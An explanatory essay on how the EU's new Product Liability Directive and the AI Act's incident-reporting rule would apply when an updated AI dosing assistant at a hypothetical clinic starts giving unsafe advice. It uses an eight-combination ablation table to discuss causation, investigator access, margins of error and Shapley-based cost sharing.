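The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies joint and several liability to harm caused by defective products, including software and AI systems. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains. Only individuals can claim, so a patient could use the Directive but the clinic couldn't use it to recover its own losses.

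A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, which is a different baseline from the clinic's old system. Under Article 7 of the text published by the Council of the European Union, a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. The old assistant's 2% failure rate therefore wouldn't prove the new one defective, although unsafe answers to 40% of dosing questions probably would.

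Several parties can be liable for the same damage:

- the manufacturer of the whole product, including for defects in components it integrated
- the manufacturer of a component whose defect made the product defective
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service
- the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU

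The clinic might itself count as a manufacturer, because the definition includes organisations that develop a product for their own use. A supplier is liable for its component only if that component was defective. This could be hard to show in an entangled failure, since each of the clinic's new factors fails only 3% or 4% of the time when introduced alone. The company that combined the parts is then the easiest to hold liable.

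Some suppliers may owe nothing under the Directive even though their part made a big difference. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the developer of a free model might escape liability even though replacing the model had a 34-point effect. It is unclear whether a firm that sells training data would be liable. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Directive covers software but not mere digital content.

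A nurse's failure to check the dose wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, because Article 13 doesn't allow a third party's contribution to reduce liability. The patient's own fault can reduce the amount owed. A company that has paid the patient can seek money from the other liable companies under national law, although it may have agreed to waive that right against a small software supplier. The Directive has no formula for dividing the compensation among them.

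Article 10 also makes the causes easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose,
- the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

Courts must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. A patient wouldn't have to explain how the assistant works internally or test eight versions of it.

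The companies can challenge each presumption and may want to use the eight failure rates to do so, but it isn't clear how far the rates would help. In the clinic where the failure is overdetermined, the data firm could show that the assistant still fails 40% of the time without the firm's data. The Directive doesn't define causation, so a national court would have to decide whether that is a defence.

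### When the rules apply

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date, and some summaries still do, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction that made the start one day earlier. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so both sets of rules will operate for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

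An update can bring an older product under the new rules if it is a substantial modification. Where product safety law sets no threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must alter or increase the danger. The clinic's rise from 2% to 40% clearly meets the condition on danger. Whether the update meets the other condition depends on what the risk assessment foresaw.

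Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many are behind. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland still hadn't published a draft, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. Delay matters because a directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law implements it.

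The drafts also differ on causation. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to trigger. Italy has a separate law for people harmed by AI systems, in force since 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, it provides for disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causation that defendants can rebut.

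A separate EU directive on AI liability would have gone further, but the Commission withdrew its proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and how hard it is to assign responsibility along the AI supply chain. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still split in late October over reviving such rules.

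Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They generally have to report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner for deaths and some other cases. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

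Article 73 doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could comply without testing factors in combination. But until the provider has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. Engineers should therefore save the failing system and run their ablations on a copy.

Mondaq reports that the high-risk deadlines have moved to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A dosing assistant could fall into the second group. Article 73 may formally apply earlier because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk requirements, but it would have little practical effect until those systems are regulated as high-risk.

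### Who can run which tests

Investigators can test only the factors they can change. A clinic that rents its model can usually edit just the instructions and records. A developer can also retrain the model, but may have no right to see the clinic's patient records. With the same eight failure rates, they could honestly reach very different conclusions:

| Investigator | Combinations available (M D C) | Failure rates (%) | Likely conclusion |
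|---|---|---|---|
| clinic that can edit only the context | 110, 111 | 10, 40 | the new context adds 30 points |
| clinic that also kept the old assistant | 000, 001, 110, 111 | 2, 3, 10, 40 | the new assistant and new context fail badly together |
| developer without the new context | 000, 100, 010, 110 | 2, 4, 3, 10 | the assistant never fails more than 10% of the time |

The clinic that kept its old assistant can detect a large interaction (40 − 10 − 3 + 2 = 29 points), but it can't tell whether the new model or the new data is involved. The developer can separate those two but never sees the failure at its worst. They would have to share what they have to fill in the whole table.

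Under Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Under the Council's text, this can include new documents that compile or classify the available evidence. It is much less clear whether a court could order a developer to retrain a model to create new evidence.

Contracts can provide for that. Matheson advises companies to settle who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act. It also advises them to secure access to the information needed for an investigation. The clinic could also require suppliers to keep old versions and to run agreed tests after a serious failure.

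Another problem, besides access, is that a company that investigates itself chooses the baseline, so it can influence the finding without falsifying a result. The firm that wrote the clinic's instructions would naturally choose the common template, which makes the instructions' effect look small. xAI could call the cause of Grok's posts independent of the model even though the tests it reported never changed the model.

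Companies' investigations of their own failures are still useful, because companies usually know their systems best. OpenAI and Anthropic have both criticised their own decisions in published accounts. But someone without a stake in the result should choose at least one of the baselines, and the investigators should write down every baseline before they run the tests.

### The clinic's finding

Suppose the engineers ran each of the eight combinations 200 times and got the rates in the original table. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for a rate of 6%, 4 for 10%, 5 for 12% and 7 for 40%.

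These margins affect the advice. Restoring the model gives a rate 4 points lower than restoring the context, but the margin on that difference is about 5 points. The engineers can say that either change helps a great deal, but they can't be confident about which works better. Their finding might read:

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Failure | The updated assistant gave unsafe advice in 40% of test runs on dosing questions, compared with 2% for the old system. The rise is 38 points, give or take 7. |
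| Baselines | We used the previous base model, fine-tuned on the same data as the version it replaced; the previous fine-tuning data; and the previous instructions and records, swapped together. |
| Combinations tested | We ran all eight combinations 200 times each, with the same questions, tools and settings. |
| Single fixes | Restoring only the old model lowers the rate to 6%, only the old data to 12%, and only the old context to 10%. These reductions overlap, so nobody should add them together. |
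| Double fixes | Restoring any two factors lowers the rate to 3% or 4%. |
| Interactions | The changes account for 4 points of the rise separately and another 14 in pairs. The remaining 20 points, give or take 11, appear only when all three are new. |
| Another baseline | With a template that many clinics use in place of the new context, the rate was 36%. The difference of 4 points, give or take 10, could be chance. |
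| Not tested | We trained each version of the assistant only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary with retraining. We didn't separate the instructions from the records, test questions about anything except dosing, or measure how often staff would catch a bad answer. |
| Immediate action | Restore the old context today, because it is the quickest change. Keep a pharmacist's check on every dose, since a 10% failure rate is still unsafe. |
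| Dividing the cost | If the suppliers agree to split shared effects equally, their Shapley shares are 14.7 points for the model, 11.2 for the data and 12.2 for the context. This is a rule for sharing a bill, not a measurement of fault. |
| Responsibility | These tests don't show who broke a duty, who could have foreseen the failure or who had the power to stop the release. The contracts, warnings and release records should be examined separately. |
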